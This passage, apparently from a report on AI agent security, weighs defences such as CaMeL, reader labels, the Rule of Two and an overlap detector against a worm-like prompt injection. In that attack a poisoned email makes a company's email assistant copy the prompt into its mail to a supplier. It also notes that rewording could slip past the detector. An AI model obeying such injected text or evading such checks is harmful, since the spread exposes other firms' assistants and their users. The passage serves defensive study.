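Cohen and colleagues discuss the option of storing emails only from known senders. This would keep out the stranger's email, but it would also exclude useful messages from new contacts. It would not protect the supplier if the company's assistant were infected, because the copy would come from a known customer.

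If the poisoned email reaches the model, the model's training will usually stop the attack. In the test that Cross reports, GPT-6 Sol let through 2.87% of attempts, and an equally resistant model would let through the same share here. Marking the email as untrusted might lower that rate further, but by an unknown amount.

CaMeL would prevent the email from adding recipients or starting new tasks. It might not keep the prompt out of the message to the supplier, because the employee asked for that message and the quarantined model may help write it. A rule based on the reader labels could stop the copy by forbidding the assistant to send the stranger's text to anyone who hadn't received the original, but it would also interfere when the employee wanted to share something from another person's email.

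Sealed start-up files would not stop the prompt, because it is in the mailbox. Restricting the assistant after it reads untrusted text would stop it from sending the copy automatically. But nearly every email is untrusted, so the employee would have to approve almost everything the assistant sends. The Rule of Two would also require this approval, because the assistant reads untrusted messages, has access to private ones and can send new ones.

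The overlap detector would probably catch the prompt if the assistant copied it word for word, even if the text was invisible on screen. An employee who read the draft carefully would catch a visible copy, since a letter to a supplier shouldn't contain a stranger's instructions.

Imperfect layers can work well together. If 2.87% of attempts get past the model and the detector misses 6.4% of those, only about 0.18% of attempts produce a copy that leaves the company unnoticed. An infected assistant would then have to expose an average of about 540 others to the prompt to infect one. This assumes that the two layers fail independently. An attacker could make the combined protection much weaker by finding wording that both persuades the model and avoids close copying. Rewording would not get around the rule about permitted readers, because the software applies it based on where the text came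 from.
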